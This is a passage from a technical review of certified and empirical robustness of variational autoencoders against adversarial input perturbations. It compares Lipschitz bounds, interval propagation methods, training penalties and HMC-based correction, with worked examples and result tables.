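P(D > r) ≤ M_g² [M_μ²‖δ‖² + (M_σ‖δ‖ + 2‖σ(x)‖)²] / r².

The other treats the shift and the noise separately. By the triangle inequality, the codes can be r/M_g apart only if the noise alone contributes at least r/M_g − M_μ‖δ‖. When we divide each noise coordinate by its standard deviation, square the results and add them up, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are latent variables. The probability that D exceeds r is then at most the probability that this sum exceeds

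u = (r/M_g − M_μ‖δ‖)² / (M_σ‖δ‖ + 2‖σ(x)‖)².

This step requires r/M_g to be at least M_μ‖δ‖. Barrett and colleagues bound the chi-squared tail with a closed formula that applies for d ≥ 2 latent variables and u > d − 2:

P(χ² ≥ u) ≤ C u^(d/2) e^(−u/2) / (u − d + 2), with C = exp(½(d − (d − 1) log d))/√π.

To get a margin, we set either bound equal to the tolerated failure probability 1 − ε and solve for the length of the perturbation. With Markov's inequality, the margin R is at least the larger root of

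(M_σ² + M_μ²)R² + 4M_σ‖σ‖R + 4‖σ‖² − (1 − ε)(r/M_g)² = 0.

The solution printed in their Lemma 2 has 4‖σ‖ where this equation has 4‖σ‖², although the equation in their proof is correct. With all three constants equal to 5, r = 8, ε = 0.5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, the correct root is 0.139 and the printed formula gives 0.114, a margin that is smaller than necessary but still safe. When ‖σ‖ is above 1, the printed formula gives a margin that is too large, so it is unsafe to use as printed.

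If σ is a fixed setting and doesn't depend on the input, M_σ drops out and the margin is the same for every input:

R ≥ √((1 − ε)(r/M_g)² − 4‖σ‖²) / M_μ.

A developer can choose every quantity in this formula before training. With ten latent variables, r = 8, ‖σ‖ = 0.1 and the same Lipschitz constant for encoder and decoder, the two bounds give these margins:

| Level ε | Constants of 5, Markov | Constants of 5, chi-squared | Constants of 10, Markov | Constants of 10, chi-squared |
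|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.053 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 0.093 | 0.158 | 0.015 | none |
| 0.99 | none | 0.127 | none | none |

Both proofs are valid, so the larger of the two margins applies. Markov's inequality gives the larger margin at level 0.5, but it weakens quickly as the level ε rises, and only the chi-squared tail bound certifies a nonzero margin at 0.99. Doubling both the encoder and decoder constants cuts the Markov margin at level 0.5 by a factor of about four, since each contributes a factor of two.

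For comparison, a system that decodes the encoder mean without sampling has a deterministic margin of at least r/(M_g M_μ), which is 0.32 when both constants are 5 and 0.08 when both are 10.

### Training a VAE with known constants

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of an ordinary trained network is hard, so Barrett and colleagues build a limit on the constant into the network. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so a network with L layers stays within a target constant M if each layer has a constant of at most M^(1/L). They make each weight matrix orthonormal, which sets all its singular values to 1, and multiply the layer's output by M^(1/L).

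The method for doing this, Björck orthonormalization, repeats the update

W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

Each iteration changes every singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. The researchers use three iterations per forward pass at first and 50 in a final round of fine-tuning. Since s(3 − s²)/2 has absolute value at most 1 for s between 0 and 2, stopping early preserves the guarantee if the singular values start in that range, but leaves the network less sensitive than its limit allows.

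The activation function must not stretch distances either. ReLU satisfies this, but it shrinks gradients by setting values to zero, which restricts the functions that a Lipschitz-constrained network can represent. Barrett and colleagues instead use GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the gradient's length.

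They trained three-layer, fully connected VAEs this way on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. In every test, the margin estimated by attack was larger than the certified one, as it should be. The certified margins were often much smaller than the estimates, and the researchers think this may be unavoidable for a guarantee given before training. A perturbation of length 0.22 is tiny for an MNIST image. It could change one pixel by 0.22, or all 784 by 0.008 each.

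Part of this looseness is avoidable, though. The decoder in these experiments ends in a sigmoid, whose slope is never more than 1/4, so the decoder's true Lipschitz constant is at most M/4. Using M/4 in the global formula raises the margin at level 0.5 from 0.22 to 0.90 for constants of 5, and from 0.053 to 0.23 for constants of 10, without changing the trained model. The proof also uses 4‖σ‖² for the total noise variance, although two encodings with the same fixed σ have a total variance of only 2‖σ‖².

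The Lipschitz constraint worsens reconstruction quality. Among the models Barrett and colleagues trained, those with larger estimated margins assigned the MNIST test images a lower log-likelihood. Barrett and colleagues put the useful range of Lipschitz constants at about 5 to 10. Smaller constants degraded reconstructions too much, and larger ones left the models about as robust as standard VAEs.

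Lipschitz-constrained VAEs also spread their codes far beyond the prior, plausibly because a decoder with a small Lipschitz constant needs distant codes to produce distant images. For example, a decoder with a constant of 5/4 can produce two images 9.4 apart only from codes at least 7.5 apart, while two random draws from a ten-dimensional standard Gaussian are typically only about 4.5 apart. Few training codes then fall near the prior's center, so decoding random draws from the prior may give poor images. Giving the KL term extra weight reduced the spread.

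### The two margins on the example

The example has one latent variable, so the closed chi-squared formula does not apply and only the Markov form of the Lipschitz certificate is available. With r = 0.5, ‖σ‖ = 0.1, a decoder constant of 1 and an encoder constant of 5, this form gives √(0.5 × 0.25 − 0.04)/5 = 0.058 at level 0.5.

| Level ε | True margin, clean mean reconstruction | Local bound | True margin, independent sample | Lipschitz bound (Markov) |
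|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.100 | 0.058 |
| 0.9 | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.064 | none |
| 0.99 | 0.053 | 0.051 | 0.034 | none |

Both proofs use the exact sensitivity, because the model is linear and its Jacobian and Lipschitz constant are both 5. The whole gap between 0.058 and 0.100 therefore comes from the treatment of the noise. Markov's inequality uses only the average squared distance and ignores how rarely Gaussian samples fall far from the mean. Using 2‖σ‖² instead of 4‖σ‖² raises the bound to 0.065. Keeping 4‖σ‖² but replacing Markov's inequality with the exact chi-squared distribution for one latent variable gives 0.073.

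The local bound compares less favorably with the Lipschitz bound in a deep network than in this table. It relies on a first-order approximation that is exact for a linear encoder but may be wrong for a deep one, whereas the Lipschitz bound holds for any network that meets its constraints.

### Propagating intervals to the ELBO

Condessa and Kolter certify the worst-case ELBO. Their method, interval bound propagation, tracks a lower and an upper limit on the value of each unit in the network. It starts with a box around the input that contains every perturbed input within an l∞ budget. At a linear layer, the upper limit of an output combines the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights, and the lower limit does the reverse. An increasing activation function maps the two limits to new ones.

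The encoder gives an interval for each latent mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given noise draw η, the same rules give an interval for z = μ + ση, which then passes through the decoder. The ELBO certificate combines the largest possible squared error between the perturbed input and its reconstruction with the largest possible KL divergence. Both maxima have simple formulas because each pixel and each latent variable contributes separately. For each latent variable, the KL term is largest when μ is at the end of its interval farther from zero and σ is at one of the ends of its interval.

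In the example, an l∞ budget of 0.1 around (1, 0) gives x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. The encoder mean then lies between 0.41 and 1.59, which is its exact range. The first coordinate of the perturbed input and its mean reconstruction can differ by at most 0.49, because x₁ appears in both and cancels. Interval arithmetic misses this cancellation because it treats the two as independent. It allows x₁ = 0.9 in the input together with a code computed from x₁ = 1.1, so its bound on the difference is 0.69. With a decoder variance of 1/99, the worst perturbation lowers the ELBO by 13.1, while the certified bound on the decrease is 30.3.

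Another part of that gap arises because the bound takes the worst case separately for each noise draw and then averages, so it also covers an attacker who knows the noise. The average has to be estimated from sampled noise.

The paper's notation defines the encoder's limits as the smaller and larger of its outputs for two images, one with every pixel lowered by the budget and one with every pixel raised. This is wrong for most networks and could mislead someone writing the code. For example, the encoder x₁ − x₂ returns the same value for both images, although its output can change by 0.2 in either direction when the budget is 0.1. The layer-by-layer rules give the correct limits.

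Every step is differentiable, so Condessa and Kolter train the VAE to maximize the certified value instead of the ordinary ELBO. They call the result proVAE. The table gives average test values, and each certified value applies to the l∞ radius used in training.

| Training radius | MNIST, clean ELBO | MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, clean ELBO | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard VAE) | −28.36 | −28.36 | −76.13 | −76.13 |
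| 0.01 | −32.35 | −36.06 | −92.74 | −111.55 |
| 0.02 | −33.97 | −39.21 | −97.39 | −132.14 |
| 0.05 | −36.78 | −44.39 | −105.17 | −193.91 |
| 0.1 | −43.41 | −54.49 | −138.55 | −296.52 |

The standard VAE is certified only at radius zero, so its certificate gives no guarantee for perturbed inputs. On MNIST, training at radius 0.1 lowers the clean ELBO by about 15, but it guarantees that no perturbation of that size can push the average ELBO below −54.49. An attack on ten digits lowered the standard VAE's ELBO to −113.97. The same attack on the same digits lowered the robust model's ELBO from −41.31 to −50.06, which suggests that its certified bound isn't far from the true worst case.

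Training at a radius of only 0.01 lowers the clean ELBO by about 4. When this model was attacked at ten times that radius, its ELBO fell to −59.08 on the ten digits, so it gained most of the practical protection with about a quarter of the loss in clean ELBO. But its certificate does not cover attacks that large.

Robustness lowers the clean ELBO much more on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.1 the clean ELBO drops by 62 to −138.55, and the certified value is −296.52, more than twice as far below zero. Images generated by the most robust models are blurs on CIFAR-10 and less sharp on MNIST.

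### Bounding a quantile with a box of codes

An ELBO certificate limits reconstruction error only indirectly, but the same intervals can bound that error directly. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) does this with CIVET, which requires neither a Lipschitz constraint nor a fixed σ.

The method uses a set of codes that contains the latent sample with probability at least ε for every encoding the attacker can reach. The decoder's largest error on this set is an upper bound on the ε-quantile of the error under any allowed perturbation, because the sample lands in the set with probability at least ε, and whenever it does, the error is no larger than that maximum. The maximum doesn't depend on the random sample, so any method for bounding an ordinary network can handle the decoder.

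CIVET propagates intervals through the encoder to get limits for each latent mean and an upper limit for each standard deviation. It then builds a box by extending each mean's interval equally on both sides, just far enough to contain the required probability in the worst case, which is a Gaussian centered at one end of the interval with the largest standard deviation. In the example, with an l2 budget of 0.08 and ε = 0.9, the mean ranges from 0.6 to 1.4 and the box from 0.47 to 1.53. The resulting bound on the 0.9-quantile is 0.53, which equals the true value, whereas the Markov bound certified no margin at this level.

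The box is less efficient with many latent variables. For a box in 32 dimensions to hold 95% of the probability, the interval for each dimension must hold 99.84% of that dimension's probability, so it must extend about three standard deviations in each direction. The box's corners then lie about 17 standard deviations from its center, while samples are typically less than 6 away. The decoder bound therefore has to cover many codes that almost never occur.

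During training, CIVET minimizes a weighted sum of the decoder's worst errors on three boxes that hold 65%, 80% and 95% of the probability. Xu and colleagues compared it with standard training and with training on attacked images. The table gives mean squared error per pixel, with certificates for the 0.95-quantile.

| Dataset and l∞ budget | Training | Clean | Maximum damage attack | Certified |
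|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.0873 | 0.1426 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Attacked images | 0.0025 | 0.0102 | 0.0648 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0078 | 0.0089 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 0.0041 | 0.0801 | 0.2098 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Attacked images | 0.0043 | 0.0093 | 0.0760 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0124 | 0.0153 |

A certified error of 0.0089 on MNIST corresponds to an l2 distance of about 2.6 for the whole image, much tighter than the threshold of 8 used for the Lipschitz certificates. For CIVET, the error found by the attack is also close to the certified bound, so the true worst case is known to within about 15%.

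On CIFAR-10, the model trained on attacked images has lower error than CIVET both on clean images and under the maximum damage attack. But a latent attack raises that model's error to 0.0173, above CIVET's certified bound of 0.0153, so CIVET has the lower worst-case error.

Xu and colleagues also trained Lipschitz-constrained VAEs. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, their clean error was 0.0112 and their certified error was 0.0267, both nearly twice as high as CIVET's. The results were closer on MNIST, where both methods used fully connected networks. CIVET had slightly lower clean and certified errors at a budget of 0.1, but at 0.3 the Lipschitz model had a lower certified error, 0.0486 compared with CIVET's 0.0507.

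The l∞ budgets may favor CIVET, because intervals suit them while a Lipschitz constraint limits sensitivity in l2. An l∞ budget of 0.1 on MNIST includes perturbations with an l2 length of 2.8. For perturbations of that length, Lipschitz constants of 5 for the encoder and 5/4 for the decoder would alone guarantee only that the mean reconstruction moves by at most 17.5.

CIVET took 296 minutes to train on CIFAR-10, compared with 73 for the Lipschitz model and 45 for standard training, mainly because each of the three boxes needs its own pass through the decoder. Training with only the 95% box took 86 minutes, but the clean error rose to 0.0075 and the certified error to 0.0219.

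### How large a model these methods can handle

The image VAEs that Xu and colleagues certified have three convolutional layers and one linear layer in both the encoder and the decoder, and up to 64 latent variables. CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 pixels. They also certified a VAE that predicts radio channels for mobile networks, with seven linear layers in both the encoder and the decoder and 50 latent variables. For perturbations of up to 25% of the average signal amplitude, the certified signal-to-noise ratio was −2.35 dB with standard training, which means more noise than signal, and 13.88 dB with CIVET. On unperturbed inputs, CIVET lowered the ratio from 17.79 to 15.82 dB.

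Interval bounds usually get looser with every layer, which makes deep networks hard to certify unless training keeps the intervals narrow. More precise verifiers exist, including the one in *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021), which generalizes Lagrangian duality, a standard way to bound a constrained maximum, to requirements that involve probabilities. The paper proves that the best choice of multipliers makes the bound exact, but its practical algorithms use restricted forms of these multipliers. Xu and colleagues based the verifier for their certified results on this approach.

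Smoothing can certify larger networks because it only requires running the model on many noisy inputs, without analyzing its internals. Kumar and Goldstein certified a face detector, whose bounding box kept at least 80% overlap with the original box in the median case for l2 perturbations of up to 0.5. They also certified BigGAN, which generates 128 × 128 pixel images, against perturbations of up to 0.05 to its 128 latent variables rather than to an image. The guarantee covers only the smoothed model, so a developer has to deploy that version, which needs more computation for each input.

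The VAEs in current image generators are much larger than those in these experiments. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) fine-tunes the VAE of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on attacked images to make it more robust. These images are 256 × 256 pixels, with 64 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. The l∞ budget is 8/255, the same as Xu and colleagues used, but the paper tests robustness only with attacks and provides no certificate.

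## Lowering the worst-case error in training and at inference

Certified training has so far worked only for small VAEs, and it raises their error on unperturbed inputs. Other defenses reduce the damage from known attacks but don't prove that a stronger attack would fail. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (Willetts, Camuto and colleagues, 2019) identifies two weaknesses, and most of these other defenses target one of them. The encoder can turn a small change in the input into a large change in the code, and the decoder can turn a small change in the code into a large change in the image.

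A fair test of such a defense needs an attacker who knows about it. The attacker has to compute gradients through the defended model and, if the defense adds a step at inference, account for that step too.

### A heavier KL term and a noisier encoder

A β-VAE multiplies the KL term of the ELBO by a factor β:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Camuto and colleagues proved that, for a given decoder, the best encoding is proportional to p(z)p(x|z)^(1/β). A β above 1 flattens the likelihood, so the encoding spreads out towards the prior. They also tested adding noise more directly by training with an encoder standard deviation of σ(x) + τ, where τ is a constant.

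Noise helps because it gives the decoder many neighboring codes for the same input, and the decoder has to return roughly the same image for all of them. Willetts and colleagues describe a VAE with almost no noise as a lookup table, in which two neighboring codes can stand for unrelated images.

Camuto and colleagues trained some MNIST models with β set to 0.1, 1 or 10 and others with τ set to 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. They ran the maximum damage attack on each trained model, so the attacker knew the defense. With larger β or τ, the estimated margins at r = 4 and level one half grew, and the original image stayed more probable under the attacked encoding.

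They also argue that a larger β shrinks the encoder's Jacobian J. However, the approximation they cite penalizes ‖Jx‖², which measures the Jacobian's effect on the input. In the two-coordinate example, J maps the normal input (s, 0) to s whatever the weight on x₂ is, so this penalty does not reduce the dangerous weight of √24. The evidence is also unclear, because the Jacobian norm falls as β rises according to the main text but rises according to the appendix captions. The captions are probably mistaken, since they present the rise as support for the same theory.

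We can work out what retraining does to the example. Let s have variance 1, keep the decoder variance at v = 1/99, and let training choose the encoder mean kx₁ + √24·x₂ and the decoder (wz, 0). For a fixed noise level σ, the optimum satisfies

k² + σ² = σ/√v and w = k/(k² + σ²).

For a β-VAE, σ² = βv, k² = 1 − βv and w = k. The table gives the expected squared error on clean inputs and the margins for r = 0.5 against the clean mean reconstruction.

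| Training | Clean error | Margin, level 0.5 | Margin, level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| β = 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| τ = 1 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

With an offset of 0.5, the encoder spreads its codes by a factor of 2.2 to make them stand out from the noise. The decoder then shrinks differences between codes by a factor of 0.44, which also shrinks the shift an attacker causes. A heavier KL term discourages distant codes, so it adds noise without this benefit. An offset of 0.1 would change almost nothing, because training would lower the learned part of σ to compensate. With many latent variables, a large β can also switch off the less useful ones, which removes their sensitivity. This effect can't appear in an example with one latent variable.

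### When noise defeats its own purpose

Too much noise makes r-robustness fail even without an attack. With the example's original decoder, more than half of the clean reconstructions move by over 0.5 when σ exceeds 0.74. A retrained decoder tolerates more noise, but at level 0.9 the retrained example has no margin left at β = 11 or τ = 1.1. For the same reason, the minimum r that Camuto and colleagues measured in trained models rose with both β and τ.

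Raising β further can hide the failure. At β = 99, the encoder in the example gives the same output for every input and the decoder always returns (0, 0), so the margin is infinite even though the model is useless.

The clean error rises quickly in practice as β increases. In *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak report squared errors on MNIST of 579 for β = 1, 824 for β = 2, 1,485 for β = 5 and 2,499 for β = 10.

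### Penalizing total correlation

Willetts and colleagues looked for a way to add noise at a lower cost in reconstruction quality. Let q(z) be the average of the encodings over the whole dataset. Its total correlation,

TC = KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)),

measures how strongly the latent variables depend on one another. The β-TCVAE maximizes the ELBO minus (β − 1)TC. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the encoder noise of a β-VAE leveled off at β = 10, while that of a β-TCVAE did not. The penalty is also gentler on reconstructions: at β = 10 on MNIST, Kuzina and colleagues measured a squared error of 1,686 for the β-TCVAE, compared with 2,499 for the β-VAE.

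Willetts and colleagues used a targeted latent attack on these models with images of simple shapes, chairs and faces. The attacked encoding ended further from the target encoding as β increased, although in many cases the trend reversed once β became too large.

To recover image quality, they turned to hierarchical VAEs, which have several layers of latent variables. Their first version passed only the bottom layer to the decoder, and the penalty did not make it more robust. They suspect that an attacker needed to control only that layer. Their final model, the Seatbelt-VAE, passes every layer to the decoder and penalizes the total correlation of the top layer. They also adapted the attack to sum the divergences from the target's encoding over all layers, which worked better than attacking the top or bottom layer alone.

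Each model was attacked 500 times with each of three methods: a KL latent attack, a Wasserstein latent attack and an output attack. For four-layer models at the largest β, the KL divergence remaining after the latent attack grew by a factor of about 10 million, and the target's negative log-likelihood doubled. The change in likelihood is more informative about the images, because a KL divergence can become huge when the encodings are narrow.

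Both figures show only that the attacker missed the target. In the paper's CelebA example, the attacked β-TCVAE produces a face that resembles neither the target nor the original, which would be a success for a maximum damage attack. The Seatbelt-VAE's output still resembles the original, but the study includes no untargeted attack. Searches also fail easily on hierarchical models, as the results for DRAW and NVAE showed. The output attack makes such a failure less likely here but doesn't rule it out.

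Seatbelt-VAEs reconstruct clean images better than single-layer models with the same penalty, and often as well as a standard VAE. But they need a larger network and large training batches, since a small batch gives a poor estimate of the total correlation.

### Why studies of the β-VAE disagree

The total-correlation penalty comes from research on disentanglement, which tries to make each latent variable represent one property of the data. Willetts and colleagues found that better disentanglement did not generally explain their gains in robustness. Using simulated galaxy images, Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues (*Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*, 2025) reached a different conclusion. The β-VAE they tested separated the galaxies' properties poorly and was more vulnerable than two better disentangled models, IDVAE and their own Aux-VAE.

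| Study | Models compared | Attack | Result for the β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camuto and colleagues | β of 0.1, 1 and 10 | Maximum damage, l2 budget | Margin grows with β |
| Kuzina and colleagues | Standard VAE; β of 2, 5 and 10 | Latent attack, 50 steps, l∞ budget | Better on two datasets, worse on one |
| Ganguli and colleagues | β of 10; IDVAE; Aux-VAE | One gradient step | Most vulnerable of the three |

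Only the first two studies test the effect of β. Ganguli and colleagues did not attack a standard VAE, so a β-VAE could consistently with all the results be more robust than a standard VAE but less robust than Aux-VAE. IDVAE and Aux-VAE also learn from measured properties of the galaxies, such as radius and brightness, which the β-VAE does not receive. Aux-VAE weights its own KL term by 5.

The attack takes a single step along the gradient, so it probably misses the worst perturbation for all three models. The damage measure compares the input with the reconstruction, which mixes the attack's effect with the model's ordinary error. The results also don't isolate disentanglement as the cause of robustness. When Aux-VAE received only the less important properties, its disentanglement score fell slightly, from 0.88 to 0.81, but its robustness became relatively poor.

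Kuzina and colleagues' results are the more serious challenge to β as a defense. They chose the most robust β for each dataset, and the clean errors they list for the chosen models match those for β = 2, so larger values evidently were no more robust.

### Smooth encoders and self-consistency

None of these penalties directly tests how the encoder responds to a changed input. Cemgil and colleagues' smooth encoders, from 2020, do. At each training step, a search finds the perturbation that moves the encoding furthest in Wasserstein distance, and training penalizes that distance. In outline, the objective is

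ELBO(x) − γ · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c of W₂²(q(z|x), q(z|x + δ)),

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-coordinate example, with a as the weight on x₂, the maximum is c²(1 + |a|)². The objective now has a slope that pushes a towards zero, which the standard ELBO lacks.

Their other method, the autoencoding variational autoencoder (AVAE), needs no attack during training. It encodes an input, decodes a sample from the code, encodes the result, and trains the encoder to make the second code consistent with the first. In the example, this helps only if the decoder's output includes its noise. The mean output (z, 0) is always encoded back to z, so the consistency term does not constrain a. With noise, x₂ varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, which shifts the second code by about 0.49, and the consistency term penalizes this shift.

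Kuzina and colleagues reprint Cemgil and colleagues' results for ColorMNIST, a version of MNIST with colored digits. The table shows how accurately a classifier identifies the digit from the codes under attacks with an l∞ budget. Kuzina and colleagues tested the standard VAE themselves, so the comparison with it is approximate.

| Model | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
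| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AVAE | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| AVAE with smooth encoder at 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The attack computes gradients through the trained encoder and the classifier, so it accounts for the defense. The smooth encoder trained with a perturbation budget of 0.1 loses all its protection when the attack's budget is doubled to 0.2, so developers should train with the largest attack budget they expect.

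The effect on clean reconstructions is unclear. The reprinted squared errors are about 1,370, compared with 261 for the standard VAE of Kuzina and colleagues, who suspect a mistake in the original papers. The figures also cover only classification, not worst-case reconstruction error.

Work from 2025 trains on attacked images instead of penalizing only the encoding. In Xu and colleagues' comparison with CIVET, this training greatly lowered the CIFAR-10 error under attack and only slightly worsened results on clean images, although a latent attack reversed part of the improvement. Researchers have also applied the method to Stable Diffusion's VAE, which is too large to certify with current methods.

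### Penalizing gradients

A search for the worst perturbation at every training step takes a lot of compute. Sun, Chen and Huang (2020), in *Double Backpropagation for Training Autoencoders against Adversarial Attack*, penalize a gradient instead. They minimize

L_rec + λ₁L_lat + λ₂‖∇ₓL_rec‖²,

where L_rec is the reconstruction loss and L_lat is the KL term. Training has to differentiate a quantity that is itself a gradient, hence the name double backpropagation.

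The penalty acts on the gradient of the loss, which can be small even when the reconstruction is sensitive. In the example, the mean reconstruction is exact on normal data, so its squared error is at a minimum and has zero gradient there, even though the reconstruction can move five times as far as the input. The penalty still works because of sampling noise. For one noise draw η, the derivative of the squared error with respect to x₂ is 0.2aη, whose square averages 0.04a², so training pushes a towards zero. The paper's formula averages over the noise before taking the gradient, which would cancel this effect. Its algorithm draws a sample first, and an implementation needs to do the same to keep the effect.

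In both of the paper's results tables, the column headings appear to be swapped, since they contradict the text, so the figures below follow the text. They are AUDDC scores on MNIST without and with the penalty, and higher scores mean more resistance to targeted attacks.

| Model | Clean loss | AUDDC, latent attack | AUDDC, output attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.238 → 0.319 | 0.304 → 0.550 | 0.277 → 0.447 |
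| DRAW, 1 step | 0.259 → 0.297 | 0.264 → 0.529 | 0.239 → 0.402 |
| DRAW, 16 steps | 0.174 → 0.237 | 0.409 → 0.614 | 0.143 → 0.323 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 0.133 → 0.168 | 0.693 → 0.801 | 0.361 → 0.605 |

The clean loss rises by 15% to 36% on MNIST, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that robustness comes without loss of reconstruction quality. On CelebA the loss changes by at most about 3%, but robustness also improves less. The VAE's score under the output attack rises from 0.238 to 0.369.

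The VAE's average gradient on MNIST falls from 9.5 to 0.05, a factor of nearly 190, while its AUDDC less than doubles under either attack. Small gradients at the data points therefore exaggerate the improvement. They could also stall the attacker's search. Sun and colleagues attack the defended models directly but do not adapt the search to small gradients. Their sample images are more reassuring because the attacks that still succeed change the input until it looks like the target, which is how an ideal autoencoder would fail.

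Camuto and colleagues tried a related penalty on the norm of the encoder's Jacobian, but it made the VAE worse at generating images, so they varied the encoder noise instead.

### Correcting the code at inference

Developers who can't retrain a model can still correct the latent code after encoding. Kuzina and colleagues assume that an attack moves the code to a place where the exact posterior p(z|x + δ) is low. They use the encoder's sample only as the starting point for Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves the code in random steps so that its long-run distribution matches that posterior.

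Their version, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), treats the code as a ball rolling on a surface of height

U(z) = −log p(x + δ|z) − log p(z).

Each HMC step gives the ball a random push, follows its path in small moves using the gradient of U, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for numerical error. After the last step, the decoder receives the final code.

This defense works very well in the two-coordinate example, where the error comes only from the encoder. The attack (0.02, 0.098) moves the encoder mean for (1, 0) from 1 to 1.5. With v = 1/99, the exact posterior mean is 0.99x₁, so a long enough chain brings the code back to around 1.01. An attacker who knows the defense can move the posterior mean only by changing x₁, and by at most 0.099 at a budget of 0.1.

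The theoretical argument bounds the total variation distance between the corrected encoding and the clean one. If q_t is the distribution after t steps, then

TV(q_t(z|x + δ), q(z|x)) ≤ TV(q_t(z|x + δ), p(z|x + δ)) + √(½KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z|x + δ))) + √(½KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))).

The proof applies the triangle inequality twice, then uses Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2). The first term of the bound goes to zero as the chain runs longer. The second goes to zero as the perturbation shrinks, because the KL divergence between the two exact posteriors has no first-order term in the perturbation. The third is the encoder's error on the clean input, which more steps do not reduce.

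For the example at a budget of 0.1, once the chain converges, the second term is at most 0.50 and the third at most 0.05, so the bound is 0.55. Without the correction, the actual distance is 0.99. With a deep decoder, the posterior may have several separate regions of high probability, and a chain that starts in the wrong one may not leave it in any practical time. The theorem also doesn't limit how far the reconstruction moves, since total variation ignores distance.

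Kuzina and colleagues attacked 50 images per dataset, each from ten random starts. The table shows the structural similarity between clean and attacked reconstructions, where 1 means identical.

| Dataset and l∞ budget | VAE | VAE with HMC | β-VAE | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
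| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| ColorMNIST, 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ColorMNIST, 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

The ColorMNIST figures come from the appendix, because the main text appears to repeat the β-VAE's MNIST values for ColorMNIST. HMC gives the best result in every row. It also lowers the clean squared error on MNIST from 579 to 478.

HMC sampling preserves reconstruction quality on clean inputs but lowers classification accuracy, although the abstract reports no loss of performance on such inputs. When a classifier trained on the encoder means receives HMC samples instead, its accuracy on clean images drops from 90% to 76% on MNIST and from 100% to 42% on ColorMNIST digits. Its accuracy under attack improves but stays low, at 25% on MNIST for an attack budget of 0.1.

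HMC is also slow. An MNIST image takes about 0.05 seconds with 500 steps, compared with 0.0001 without HMC. For NVAE on CelebA, 1,000 steps raise the time from 0.4 to 63 seconds per image. In tests on MNIST and ColorMNIST, most of the gain came within the first 100 steps, so a shorter chain may be enough.

The main results assume that the attacker doesn't know about HMC. In a separate test, the attacker ran HMC during the search and maximized the distance between the corrected codes. At small budgets this hardly changed the reconstructions, and at large ones the search altered the digit itself, turning a 4 into a 0 or a 9. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the search may have failed to find a stronger attack. The chain follows a new random path at each search step, which Kuzina and colleagues give as one reason the attack is difficult.

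A better test would not need gradients through the chain. With a Gaussian decoder, the attacker can pick a wrong code z* and move the input towards g(z*), which directly raises the posterior probability of z*. A second part of the perturbation could push the encoder's starting point towards z*, to exploit a chain that stops too early. GRILL's large gains on NVAE against a similar defense are another reason for caution.

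### Choosing a defense

None of these methods provides a guarantee, so an application that requires one needs either interval-based training, such as CIVET, or a Lipschitz-constrained VAE. Both require a small model and increase the error on unperturbed inputs.

If clean reconstructions matter most, training on attacked images has the best evidence; it increased clean error by 5% on CIFAR-10. With a ten-step search, each training step takes roughly eleven times as much computation, but inference is as fast as before. HMC is the alternative for a model that is already trained, if its users can wait for each image. It is a poor choice if a classifier uses the codes, unless the developer retrains that classifier on HMC samples.

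When compute is scarce, a fixed noise offset is the simplest option, since it adds almost no computation to training or inference. It is worth increasing only while the margin at a high level such as 0.9 keeps growing. Raising β adds equally little computation, but the evidence for it is less consistent and it quickly blurs the output. Double backpropagation takes more computation per training step than either, but less than a search with many steps, and its small effect on the CelebA loss makes it worth trying on natural images.

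## Anomaly detection by reconstruction error when inputs are manipulated

An anomaly detector uses a VAE's reconstruction only to decide whether an input is unusual, so an attacker only needs to change that decision, either by making an anomaly look normal or by making a normal input look anomalous. Some of the defenses in the previous section make one of these attacks harder and the other easier.

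### From reconstruction to alarm

The developer trains an autoencoder on normal data alone, expecting it to reconstruct normal inputs well and everything else badly. The detector then scores an input x by its distance from its own reconstruction,

S(x) = ‖x − g(μ(x))‖₂,

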